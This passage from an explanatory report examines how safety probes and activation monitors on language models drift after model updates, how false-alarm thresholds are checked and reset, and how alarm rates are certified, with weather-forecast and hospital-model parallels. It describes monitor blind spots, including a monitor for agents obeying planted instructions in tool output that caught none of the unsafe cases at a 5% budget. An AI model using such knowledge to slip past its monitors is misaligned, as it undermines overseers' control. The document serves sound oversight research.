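The Mistral update in the first row raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, the largest rise in any cell. Its AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed by more. False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells. In those ten, the probes also caught more harmful prompts, so the downside was extra work for whoever handles the alarms. The result in the last row is more dangerous because the guardrail raised fewer alarms and missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts. An overseer might well have mistaken the drop in alarms for good news.

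Eight of the ten doublings were among the first nine cells, where a base model was turned into an instruct model. The other cells tested later updates, but they also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts and which tokens they averaged over, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update. They did rule out hardware as the explanation, because running the same Mistral weights on two types of graphics processor changed the false-alarm rate by at most 0.3% in relative terms.

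### Why the alarm rate moves so much

A small shift in all the scores can greatly change how many of them exceed a threshold far from the mean. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 1% false alarms. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and 9.2% of harmless prompts reach it. If the scores also spread out by 30%, the threshold is 1.33/1.3 = 1.02 new standard deviations above the mean, and the rate rises to 15.4%. The extra spread alone would raise the rate from 1% to 3.7%.

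Shire and Kim's two-moment model tests whether these two changes are enough to explain what happened. It takes each harmless prompt's old score $x$ and computes

$$\tilde x = \mu_1 + (x-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are those after it. The modelled false-alarm rate is the share of the values $\tilde x$ that reach the old threshold. This formula doesn't assume a bell curve, because it keeps the shape of the old scores and only moves and stretches it.

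In the second group of updates, the formula came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in false-alarm rate for 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer (90.5%). Many of these were easy because the rate had hardly changed. Among the 22 where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the formula succeeded for 17, and a version that ignored the spread succeeded for nine. The formula uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-alarm rate it explains, so it describes the damage rather than forecasting it.

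The same reasoning explains why a looser target can look safer than it is. With a 5% target, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and if the mean rises by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 26%. This fivefold increase is smaller than the ninefold increase at the 1% target in relative terms, but larger in absolute terms. In the experiments, the rate at least doubled or fell by at least half in 11 of the 18 cells at the 1% target and in six at the 5% target.

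The content of an update may matter more than the length of training. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves, training it further on new examples. After 25 steps on safety examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF data set, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Neither rate got worse when training continued to 400 steps. They suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side of the activation space that the probe treats as harmful. That is plausible, but they ran each type of fine-tuning only once.

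### Checking the threshold and setting it again

The simplest check after an update is to run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many reach the threshold. Shire and Kim compared this with an estimate from the mean and standard deviation of the same prompts' scores,

$$G = \frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

where $T$ is the threshold and $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. In the example above, $G$ is 0.154/0.01, or about 15. The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

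They tried several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group, and measured the true change on other harmless prompts.

| Check after the update | Warned when the rate had doubled or halved | Stayed silent otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
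| AUROC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |

An overseer may as well count, because the estimate is no better. Measuring how similar the two models' activations are can't replace counting. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity index was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet false alarms tripled.

To repair the threshold, Shire and Kim took the new model's scores on 1,000 stored harmless prompts and moved the threshold so that 1% of those scores reached it. On other harmless prompts, the average false-alarm rate was then between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine cells of the first group. The stored prompts need no new labels, because a harmless prompt is still harmless after the model changes. But they have to come from the same population the developer used to set the original threshold. *The base case*, an anonymous study that Shire and Kim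 describe, found that using other harmless text left the rate off target.

Restoring the false-alarm rate doesn't restore detection. In the worst Mistral cell, the re-set probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update. So part of the apparent improvement to 79.1% in the table came from the probe flagging more prompts of every kind, while its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones had become slightly worse.

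An average over 1,000 redraws also hides how uncertain a single re-set is. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about ten prompts determine the threshold. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule of thumb for the number needed. A rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p/n}$. For two standard errors to be no more than a fraction $r$ of the rate itself,

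$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2p}.$$

Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 harmless prompts, and measuring a 0.1% rate that precisely takes 64,000. With fewer prompts, the results vary more. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reset a probe's threshold on 100 harmless prompts with a target rate of 5%, and the rates on new prompts ranged from 4% to 9%.

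Berlin, who works on security products at Cisco, extends the repair from one threshold to the whole scale. With every release, the developer converts the new model's raw scores so that a published score of 0.3 always means a 1% false-alarm rate, 0.5 means 0.1%, and so on, which lets customers keep their thresholds. In a test on credit card fraud, the actual false-alarm rates were within 2.3% of their targets, in relative terms, down to a rate of 0.1%. The test used the same fraud detector throughout, so it shows that the conversion works on new data from the same source. Berlin argues that it also works across releases but didn't test this.

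The insurance reviewer can borrow only part of this. A harmful prompt is still harmful when the model changes, but old marks for right and wrong answers don't carry over because the new model may answer differently. The company needs to run the new model on stored questions with known correct answers and mark the results again, much as weather services rerun a new forecasting model over past dates. The reviewer also wants to know how many of the passed answers are wrong. Right answers alone are not enough to estimate this, because it depends on the new model's accuracy and on how its wrong answers score against the threshold.

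### Stale probes and realignment

Shire and Kim took the AUROC rule in the table from the largest benchmark of probes under model updates, Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), which judges probes by how well they rank examples. Duan trained probes on two instruct models to detect harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and requests the model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in 12 ways and tested the unchanged probes at six layers, for a total of 2,520 combinations.

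The effect on the probes depended heavily on the kind of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 combinations and never took it below 0.70. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, caused drops this large in 43% of combinations and left the AUROC below 0.70 in 14%. Fine-tuning a model that was already quantised caused them in 54%, and again left 14% below 0.70. Large drops were most common for personal-data probes (57% of combinations) and least common for refusal probes (8%).

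The updated models usually still contained the information. New probes that Duan trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This makes it possible to repair the old probe without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model, fitted a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations $h'$ to approximations of the old ones, and gave $Ah'$ to the old probe. In a separate set of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and this realignment repaired all of them. For personal data, the AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

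A repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. Neither condition involves a threshold. Suppose the realigned scores have the right order and the right average but only half their former spread. The AUROC then fully recovers, but a threshold that used to be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean is now 4.65 above it, and almost no scores reach it.

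Shire and Kim tested whether a realigned probe meets its target false-alarm rate in 27 cases, nine from each of their two groups of updates and nine fine-tuned models. None had lost enough AUROC to count as stale, before or after realignment. With a map fitted by ridge regression, the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. A map that could only rotate or reflect the activations did better but still missed in 13. Someone who realigns a probe therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate afterwards, and it is then less work to reset the threshold directly unless the ranking has also got worse.

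The two studies disagree about how much the ranking usually suffers. The median fall in AUROC after LoRA fine-tuning was 0.037 in Duan's study and about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's. Shire and Kim used the layer that had ranked best on the old model, and they saw falls of up to 0.106 at other layers. Duan reports six fixed layers. The models, prompts and training also differed. Shire and Kim do not explain the discrepancy.

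A probe can still rank prompts about as well after the model's internal geometry changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful prompts on four base models and tested them on the models' instruct versions and on versions trained on a stronger model's written reasoning (distilled). In these successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The rotation alone would have left the probes on the distilled models with 82 to 86% of the separation between the two classes. They kept 88 to 98%, apparently because the direction turned partly into dimensions along which prompts hardly vary. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

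On that evidence Tsatsos calls the probes reusable. But they also flagged 29 to 42% of a separate set of prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Much of this comes from the probes themselves, which evidently respond to alarming words, and from a default threshold that nobody had tuned to a particular false-positive rate. A company that adopted such a probe because of its AUROC would still get more false positives than it expected.

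Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, try to avoid the problem by changing what the probe receives. They run a fixed set of example prompts, typically 300, through each model. For each new prompt, the probe receives the angles between that prompt's activations and those of each example. Both sets of activations come from the same model, so rotating the whole activation space leaves the angles unchanged. These probes held their AUROC better than ordinary ones after updates, and often worked on entirely different models. The evidence again concerns ranking, so a user would still need to check the threshold. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, point out that a probe can also stop measuring what it was built to measure when someone trains or otherwise optimizes a model against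 it.

### Probes that predict errors

Few studies have followed probes for wrong answers through a model update. The closest to the reviewer's problem is an anonymous submission to a 2027 conference, *Rankings survive, scales drift*, which Shire and Kim summarise. It studies probes that predict errors in models that process images and text. Training after the base stage mostly shifted all the probes' scores by a similar amount. The scores kept their order, but the probabilities were no longer calibrated.

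The proposed repair is to run unlabelled inputs through both versions of the model, compare the average scores, and shift the new scores back by the difference. This is right only if the movement in scores has nothing to do with accuracy, which can't be determined from unlabelled scores. Shire and Kim's results suggest that a uniform shift can also be too simple. It often failed to explain their false-alarm rates, because a change in the spread of scores has its largest effect far from the mean, where a 1% threshold lies. A uniform shift may be good enough for probabilities in the middle of the range.

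A rise in the model's accuracy can by itself make a fixed probe's probabilities wrong. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model's first-try accuracy rose, while the AUROC for detecting arithmetic errors from its activations varied by no more than 0.034 at any of the six positions tested. The paper's inference that probes trained on the base model should transfer to later versions is reasonable for ranking. But suppose a probe is calibrated when accuracy is 60%, and accuracy then rises to 80% while right and wrong answers keep the same distributions of scores. The prior correction for a base-rate shift multiplies the odds that an answer is right, at any given score, by 4/1.5, or 2.67. An answer scored 0.6 is now right 80% of the time, and one scored 0.3 is right 53% of the time. A reviewer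 relying on the old probabilities would check many answers that no longer need it.

### What it takes to certify an alarm rate

A re-set on stored prompts gives about the right rate on average. An overseer who wants assurance that the rate is below 5% needs a stricter calculation. Suppose $m$ independent harmless cases are available, and the overseer sets the threshold at the highest of their scores, so that an alarm requires a higher score than any of them. Call the highest-scoring 5% of all harmless cases the top group. The threshold is too low, with a true false-alarm rate above 5%, only if none of the $m$ cases happened to come from the top group. The chance of that is $0.95^m$, and for it to be at most 5%,

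$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4,$$

so 59 cases are necessary. With 58 the chance is 5.1%. Certifying 10% takes 29 cases and certifying 1% takes 299. These are the minimum for setting any threshold at all, and they don't ensure that the threshold will catch anything.

More cases allow a lower threshold. With 100 cases, the overseer can use the second-highest score, because the chance that fewer than two come from the top group is 3.7%. With the 1,000 prompts in Shire and Kim's re-set, the overseer could certify a 1% rate by setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of around the tenth. The expected false-alarm rate would then be about 0.5%, but the probe would catch fewer harmful prompts.

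Gao applied this calculation to four tasks without changing the model. In one, an agent receives tool output containing planted instructions, and the monitor predicts from the agent's next request whether the agent will follow them. The agent attempted each case ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. Gao set the thresholds on separate cases, with 95% confidence, before looking at the test results. Each cell under a budget gives the actual false-alarm rate, followed by the share of unsafe or otherwise targeted cases detected.

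| Monitor | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, activations and text | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Coming refusals, activations and text | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| Planted instructions, average activations | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
| Planted instructions, last-token activations | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Planted instructions, last-token activations and text | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
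| Failures on web tasks, last-token activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The monitor in the third row had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases when false alarms were limited to 5%. This can happen when more than 5% of harmless cases score higher than every unsafe case. For example, if 94 of 100 harmless cases score 1, the other six score 10, and every unsafe case scores 5, the AUROC is 0.94. But keeping false alarms to 5% then requires a threshold above 10, which no unsafe case reaches. In Gao's experiment, the AUROC also describes the ranking of single attempts, while the false-alarm limit applies to whole cases. Gao had required at least 40 unsafe test cases and got 38, so the detection rates are rough, but even if the monitor had caught two additional cases, it would have detected only 2 of 40.

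The other two monitors for planted instructions failed differently. Their 10% thresholds were certified to have a true false-alarm rate of at most 8.9%, but they gave false alarms in 14 and 15 of 75 test cases (18.7% and 20.0%). The certificate assumed that the test cases came from the same source as the calibration cases. If they had, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the assumption had evidently failed. A monitor that used only text also reached 20.0%, so using activations didn't cause the failure. The web tasks had only 23 independent harmless cases, and even a 10% budget requires 29, so Gao's procedure set no threshold for them.

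AUROC can also understate how useful a probe is. For high-stakes requests, adding activations to the text raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but it raised the share of those requests detected at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%.

Counting by case matters even more for agents, because a long task gives a monitor many chances to sound a false alarm. If each of $n$ steps has a false-alarm rate of $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

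$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each step has a 5% false-alarm rate and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. The chance is lower when false alarms tend to occur together, but never below 5%. To keep it at 5% for a twenty-step task with independent steps, the rate per step must be about 0.26%. The overseer can avoid assuming independence by setting the threshold from the highest score in each harmless task, which again takes at least 59 tasks.

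The effect of a model update on false alarms compounds over the steps of a task. If a monitor's false-alarm rate per step rose as much as in the worst of Shire and Kim's cells, from 1.01% to 15.12%, the share of harmless twenty-step tasks with at least one false alarm would rise from 18% to 96%, again assuming independent steps.

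## The record of weather forecast correction

Since 1969, the US weather service has used statistics fitted to past outcomes to correct the output of its computer models, and it has replaced those models many times. Its experience, and that of services elsewhere, shows how long a correction keeps working after the underlying model changes and what it takes to keep the correction up to date.

### Ensembles and their spread

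A weather model computes the future state of the atmosphere from its present state. Small errors in the starting values grow during the run, and a single run does not show how large they have become. Forecasting centres therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting values, and sometimes with different versions of its physics. These runs form an ensemble. If 40 of 50 runs produce rain, the raw forecast is an 80% chance of rain.

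In a calibrated ensemble, the observed temperature behaves like one more run. With five runs, it is equally likely to take any of six places in the order from coldest to warmest, so it should fall between the coldest and warmest runs in four cases out of six, or 66.7%. *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) checked this for a five-run ensemble at the University of Washington, using two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. The range of the runs contained only 29% of the observed temperatures and 54% of the observed air pressures.

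The spread is usually too small because the runs differ only in what the forecasters chose to vary. Forecast errors can come from the starting values, the conditions at the edge of the region, the model's physics or its numerical approximations, and most ensembles capture only some of these. All five Washington runs used the same weather model, so a mistake in its physics could push every run in the same direction without widening the spread. Agreement among repeated answers from one language model has the same weakness. Still, on days when the Washington runs disagreed more about air pressure, the forecasts tended to be further off, with a correlation of 0.42, though for temperature the correlation was only 0.18.

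### Model Output Statistics

Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry of the US weather service developed Model Output Statistics (MOS) in the late 1960s and defined it in a paper of 1972. Dallavalle (2020), who worked on the system for decades, tells its history in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*. The method is a regression of observed weather on the model's own past forecasts:

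$$Y = a_0 + a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + \dots + a_kX_k.$$

Here $Y$ is the quantity to forecast at a weather station, and the $X$s are mostly values that the model predicted for that place, such as humidity or wind. A computer first picks the predictor that explains the most variation in $Y$, then keeps adding the predictor that most increases the explained variation, and stops when the increase is too small. If the model is always two degrees too warm at some station, the fitted equation subtracts the two degrees.

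The developers set $Y$ to 1 when it rained and 0 when it didn't, so the equation's output approximates the probability of rain. The output can fall below 0 or rise above 1, which the logistic function in a modern probe prevents. They had too few cases to fit an equation for each station, so they pooled all the stations and fitted separate equations for summer and winter.

MOS forecasts of rain for the eastern United States began in February 1969. In January 1972, a version for the whole country except Alaska and Hawaii replaced a product that forecasters had made by judgement. Corrections of this kind are now a key part of forecasting in many countries, according to *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020), a review of practice at European services.

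Glahn and Lowry warned in 1968 that the method is useful only if the weather model changes little, both while the past forecasts are being collected and afterwards. Their early equations left some bias in the forecasts of maximum temperature and in the probabilities of frozen precipitation, which they suspected came from changes to the model during the collection period.

The service sometimes dealt with the problem by keeping an old model running. According to a historical list by NCEP, the centre that runs the US models, old models generally went out of service when new ones arrived, but one called the NGM was kept running to support MOS. In June 2006 the National Weather Service began running an interim version of its Eta model twice a day as input to the Eta MOS equations, and stopped offering the model's direct output on its servers. At other times the service refitted the equations.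 Its *Change Log* records new MOS equations in January 2015, timed to coincide with an upgrade of the global model.

### Ensemble model output statistics

The original MOS gives one number for tomorrow's temperature. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) gives a whole probability distribution and corrects its width as well as its centre. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005) introduced it in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*. In its simplest form, the forecast is a normal distribution, or bell curve,

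$$N\big(a + b\,\bar x,\; c + d\,S^2\big),$$

where $\bar x$ is the ensemble mean and $S^2$ is the ensemble variance. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ correct the centre. The constant $c$ adds uncertainty that the ensemble lacks, and $d$ determines how much the forecast widens when the runs disagree. If disagreement says nothing about the size of the error, the fit makes $d$ close to zero.

Suppose the ensemble mean is 20 °C and the variance is 1. Under a bell curve with these values, the chance of exceeding 22 °C is 2.3%, because 22 is two standard deviations above the mean. With $a=0$, $b=1$, $c=1.5$ and $d=1$, the mean stays at 20 but the variance becomes 2.5. The standard deviation is then 1.58, so 22 is 1.26 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of exceeding it rises to 10.3%.

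The fit chooses the coefficients that give the lowest average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on recent days. For a forecast that gives probability $F(t)$ to a temperature of $t$ or below, and an observed temperature $y$, the score is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}\big)^2\,dt,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}$ is 1 if $t$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. At each $t$, the squared term is the Brier penalty for the yes-or-no question of whether the temperature will be $t$ or below, and the integral adds up these penalties over all temperatures. The result is in degrees, and lower is better. If the forecast is a single number with no spread, the CRPS is the absolute error.

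For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Gneiting and colleagues derived a formula that a computer can minimise quickly:

$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\Big\{z\,[2\Phi(z)-1]+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\Big\},\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. If the temperature turns out to be exactly 20, the narrow forecast in the example scores 0.23 and the widened one 0.37. If it turns out to be 22, the narrow forecast scores 1.45 and the widened one 1.26. The fit therefore widens the forecasts only as far as the misses on past days justify.

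The CRPS penalizes a forecast only lightly for being too narrow. If the true variance in the example is 2.5, the expected score is 0.93 for the narrow forecast and 0.89 for the widened one, a difference of 4%. Yet the narrow forecast understates the chance of exceeding 22 °C by a factor of more than four. Someone who cares mainly about heat above a certain level has to check the probability of exceeding that level separately.

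The correction can also be fitted with the logarithmic score instead of the CRPS, but that score penalises large misses so heavily that a few can widen every forecast. On the Washington temperatures, it produced intervals that contained 72.7% of the observations, against a target of 66.7%. Minimising the CRPS produced intervals that contained 68.6%.

The table shows the results for two-day forecasts on 39 days in spring 2000. Each cell gives the share of observations inside the interval, the interval's average width and the CRPS. The width and CRPS are in degrees for temperature and millibars for pressure.

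| Forecast | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 28.7% / 2.55 / 2.07 | 53.9% / 3.93 / 1.61 |
| Each run corrected for bias | 31.1% / 2.44 / 1.89 | 40.7% / 2.77 / 1.66 |
| EMOS | 68.6% / 5.43 / 1.61 | 65.9% / 4.71 / 1.39 |

Correcting each run's bias made the pressure intervals worse, because it pulled the runs closer together when they were already too close. EMOS could narrow an interval as well as widen it, and in 28% of the pressure forecasts its interval was narrower than the range of the raw runs. A forecast based only on the pressures of the previous 40 days was also well calibrated, with 67.0% of observations inside the interval, but its intervals were 11.83 millibars wide.

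For the Washington results, the method gave each run its own weight instead of using only the ensemble mean. This suited the ensemble because its runs started from different centres' data, and using the mean alone made the scores up to 7% worse. When runs differ only by random changes to the starting values, there is no reason to give one more weight than another.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging (BMA), developed by Raftery and colleagues, corrects each run's bias, puts a bell curve around the corrected run, and takes a weighted average of the curves. Each curve's weight is the estimated probability that its run is the best one, based on recent performance. The variance of the combined forecast is the variance between the runs plus the variance around each run. A raw ensemble includes only the variance between the runs, so its spread can be too narrow every day even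 if it widens on uncertain days.

Suppose two equally good runs give 18 and 22 °C, and the bell curve centered on each has a variance of 1.5. The variance between the runs is 4, so the total variance is 5.5, and the combined forecast has one peak near 18 and another near 22. EMOS would give a single peak at 20. Two peaks make sense when, say, a cold front has arrived in one run but not in the other.

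In *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods* (2013), Baran, Horányi and Nemoda tested both methods on forecasts for ten Hungarian cities about two days ahead. Their ensemble had 11 runs, so its range should have contained 83.3% of the observations. These are the temperature results from May 2012 to March 2013, using the better of two ways of grouping the runs.

| Forecast | CRPS | Observations inside the interval | Interval width |
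|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.228 | 60.5% | 3.98 |
| BMA | 1.080 | 83.3% | 5.14 |
| EMOS | 1.067 | 86.1% | 5.61 |

BMA lowered the CRPS by 12%, and EMOS lowered it by 13%. Baran and colleagues preferred BMA overall because its intervals were narrower and contained almost exactly the intended share of observations. Correcting the forecasts mattered much more than which method was used. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tested several methods on its own forecasts, and EMOS gave the best results for every weather variable.

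### When the weather model changes

Forecasters usually fit EMOS and BMA to a rolling window of the most recent days, which moves forward daily. A short window adapts quickly to new seasons and new models, but the coefficients fluctuate because they are estimated from few cases. Gneiting and colleagues compared windows of 19 to 62 days for air pressure and chose 40. Errors fell sharply up to about 30 days, stayed level until 45 and then rose slowly, probably because the model's biases change with the seasons. Baran and colleagues chose 35 days for temperature and 43 for wind. *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts for power generation* (Baran and Baran, 2021) uses 51 days for wind speeds at three Hungarian wind farms, where the standard form of EMOS improved the CRPS by about 10%.

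These windows have similar lengths but contain very different amounts of data. Forty days of Washington pressures provide about 6,300 observations, while 35 days in ten Hungarian cities provide 350. The lengths are probably similar because stations in one region share the same weather on the same day, and therefore many of the same errors, so the number of days matters more than the number of readings.

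A correction fitted on a rolling window takes time to adjust to a model upgrade. Suppose the window is 40 days long, the old model was two degrees too warm, and the new version removes the bias. On the first day, the correction still subtracts two degrees, which makes the forecast two degrees too cold. After ten days, 30 of the 40 days in the window still come from the old version, and the correction subtracts 1.5 degrees. The error disappears only after 40 days. Until then, the window mixes errors from both versions, so the fitted distribution is also too wide. Vannitsem and colleagues report that corrections often get worse for a while after a model change.

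Reforecasts avoid the wait for new training cases. The centre runs the new model on past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compares the results with the weather that followed. This can provide years of training cases before the new version issues its first forecast. The US service and ECMWF both produce reforecasts for their global models. However, reforecasts take computing time that a centre could use to run its daily forecasts in finer detail. Vannitsem and colleagues weigh this computing time against the benefit for the corrections but don't quantify either, so the case for reforecasts rests more on reasoning than on a measured gain.

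Vannitsem and colleagues cite work suggesting that a correction for rare events may need many years of forecasts from several model versions, even when a shorter, consistent set of reforecasts from the current version exists. The correction can then take the model version as an extra input to account for differences between versions. The US National Weather Service also waited a long time for data when it refitted its rain equations for the NGM. It reports that the new equations used four years of the model's forecasts, compared with two years for the old ones.

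An upgrade can change which method is best, as well as its coefficients. In an earlier study, the Hungarian ensemble's range contained 46% of observed temperatures, and the best version of BMA made no bias correction. By 2012, after changes to the ensemble, its range contained about 60% of the temperatures, but its forecasts had become slightly biased, and the best version of BMA corrected for bias.

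### Testing calibration every day

Weather services also need to notice when a correction stops working. The sequential test by Arnold and colleagues works like a series of bets against the forecast, and a forecaster may check it every day. After each outcome, the test records how much probability the forecast had given to lower values. If the forecast gave a 70% chance of a temperature lower than the one observed, the test records 0.7 for that day. If the forecasts are calibrated, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

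The test bets that any unevenness in the past numbers will continue. For example, if 60% of them have been above 0.5, the test can multiply its running total, which starts at 1, by 1.2 whenever the next number is above 0.5 and by 0.8 whenever it is below. These multipliers are e-values. If the forecasts are calibrated, both outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the total does not grow on average. The chance that the total reaches 20 and raises a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. If the true share above 0.5 is 60%, the total grows by about 2% a day and typically reaches 20 after about 150 days.

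Arnold and colleagues applied the test to corrected ECMWF forecasts for 22 German weather stations. They fitted the correction, EMOS, to data from 2002 to 2008, then kept its coefficients fixed and tested the forecasts up to March 2014. The corrected forecasts were still clearly miscalibrated at many stations.

On the island of Helgoland, the evidence against the one-day temperature forecasts grew in the first half of every year but not the second. From January to June, temperatures were often higher than the forecasts implied. Arnold and colleagues had fitted one correction for April to September and another for October to March. Each correction therefore covered three months with the bias and three without it, and no single set of coefficients could be right for both.

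The wind forecasts for Schwerin were biased throughout the test period, but the bias changed direction at the end of 2011, so the opposite errors cancelled out and the recorded numbers looked almost evenly spread over the whole period. By the time the bias changed, the running total had passed ten million, which a calibrated forecast would reach with a probability of at most one in ten million. The total later fell almost to zero because the test was still betting on the old bias. A low final total therefore doesn't prove calibration, and an overseer has to look at the whole curve. At Mannheim, by contrast, the evidence against the two-day rain forecasts grew steadily because their distributions were too narrow throughout.

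These results concern a correction that nobody refitted for more than five years, so they don't show how a rolling window would have done.

### Machine-learned weather models

Some of the newest weather models are neural networks trained on past weather rather than programs that solve equations of physics. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) reports that ECMWF now issues ensemble forecasts from both kinds of model and that EMOS is among the most widely used corrections.

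AI weather models trained on past outcomes still need correction. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) found that several leading models gave uncalibrated forecasts of near-surface temperature and precipitation, especially for extremes. It also notes that a model can have a good CRPS and still be uncalibrated, as the 22 °C example would suggest. Existing correction methods seem to work on these models. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) corrected forecasts from ECMWF's AI system with open-source software and found the resulting probabilistic forecasts accurate.

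*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) reports an advantage for AI, but an earlier paper it cites reported the opposite for record-breaking extremes. Whichever type of model is more accurate may still need correction, because accuracy and calibration are different properties.

### What carries over to activations

EMOS corrects the ensemble spread much as recalibration corrects a probe's raw score. Both methods take a number that carries some information about the likely error but has the wrong scale, and fit the scale to outcomes. The weather record supports doing this routinely, even for very good models, and repeating it after every upgrade. It provides less evidence on whether activations are worth using, because EMOS needs only a model's forecasts. The closest counterpart to EMOS is therefore a correction to a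 language model's output probabilities.

The US service kept an old model running, a practice that is harder to copy with language models. The NGM and its successors forecast the same weather, so a correction fitted to the NGM stayed useful. A probe fitted to an old language model applies to that model's answers, which may differ from the new one's. At best, it could be a rough guide to which questions are hard, as the results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest.

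The biggest difference is that a weather service checks every forecast against the temperature measured the next day, while the insurance reviewer opens only the answers that score below 0.9. The reviewer therefore never learns how accurate the higher-scoring answers are. Weather stations also measure temperature with small errors, while a person or second model marking an insurance answer can misunderstand the policy in the same way as the first model.

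A right-or-wrong mark also contains less information than a temperature, which shows how far off the forecast was. The Hungarian corrections worked with 350 cases, while in the January example even 1,000 marked answers left some doubt about the corrected value of a 0.9 reading. A 40-day window is useful in weather partly because seasons change gradually, whereas new policy terms take effect overnight.

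Random checks would give the reviewer a smaller amount of the outcome data that weather services collect routinely. If someone checks 50 random answers a day, about 35 will be ones the reviewer would have passed. If the company accepts a 5% error rate among passed answers, a sequential test can multiply its total by 2 for each wrong answer and by 0.947 for each right one, so that the average multiplier is 1 when the error rate is exactly 5%. If the rate rises to 10%, the total typically reaches 20 after about 145 checked passed answers, which takes roughly four working days. Rare kinds of question would again take much longer.

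## The record of hospital risk models

A hospital risk model is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of an event, such as death after an operation, from facts like age and blood test results. Its developers fit it to data from past patients, much as researchers fit a probe to past answers.

Hospital risk forecasts are harder to check and correct than weather forecasts. A hospital that predicts one-year survival has to wait a year to check its forecast. Medical practice also changes, so patients with the same age and blood tests may face a different risk a few years later. Unlike a weather forecast, a risk forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, because a doctor who sees that a patient is likely to die may be able to prevent the death.

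### Heart surgery

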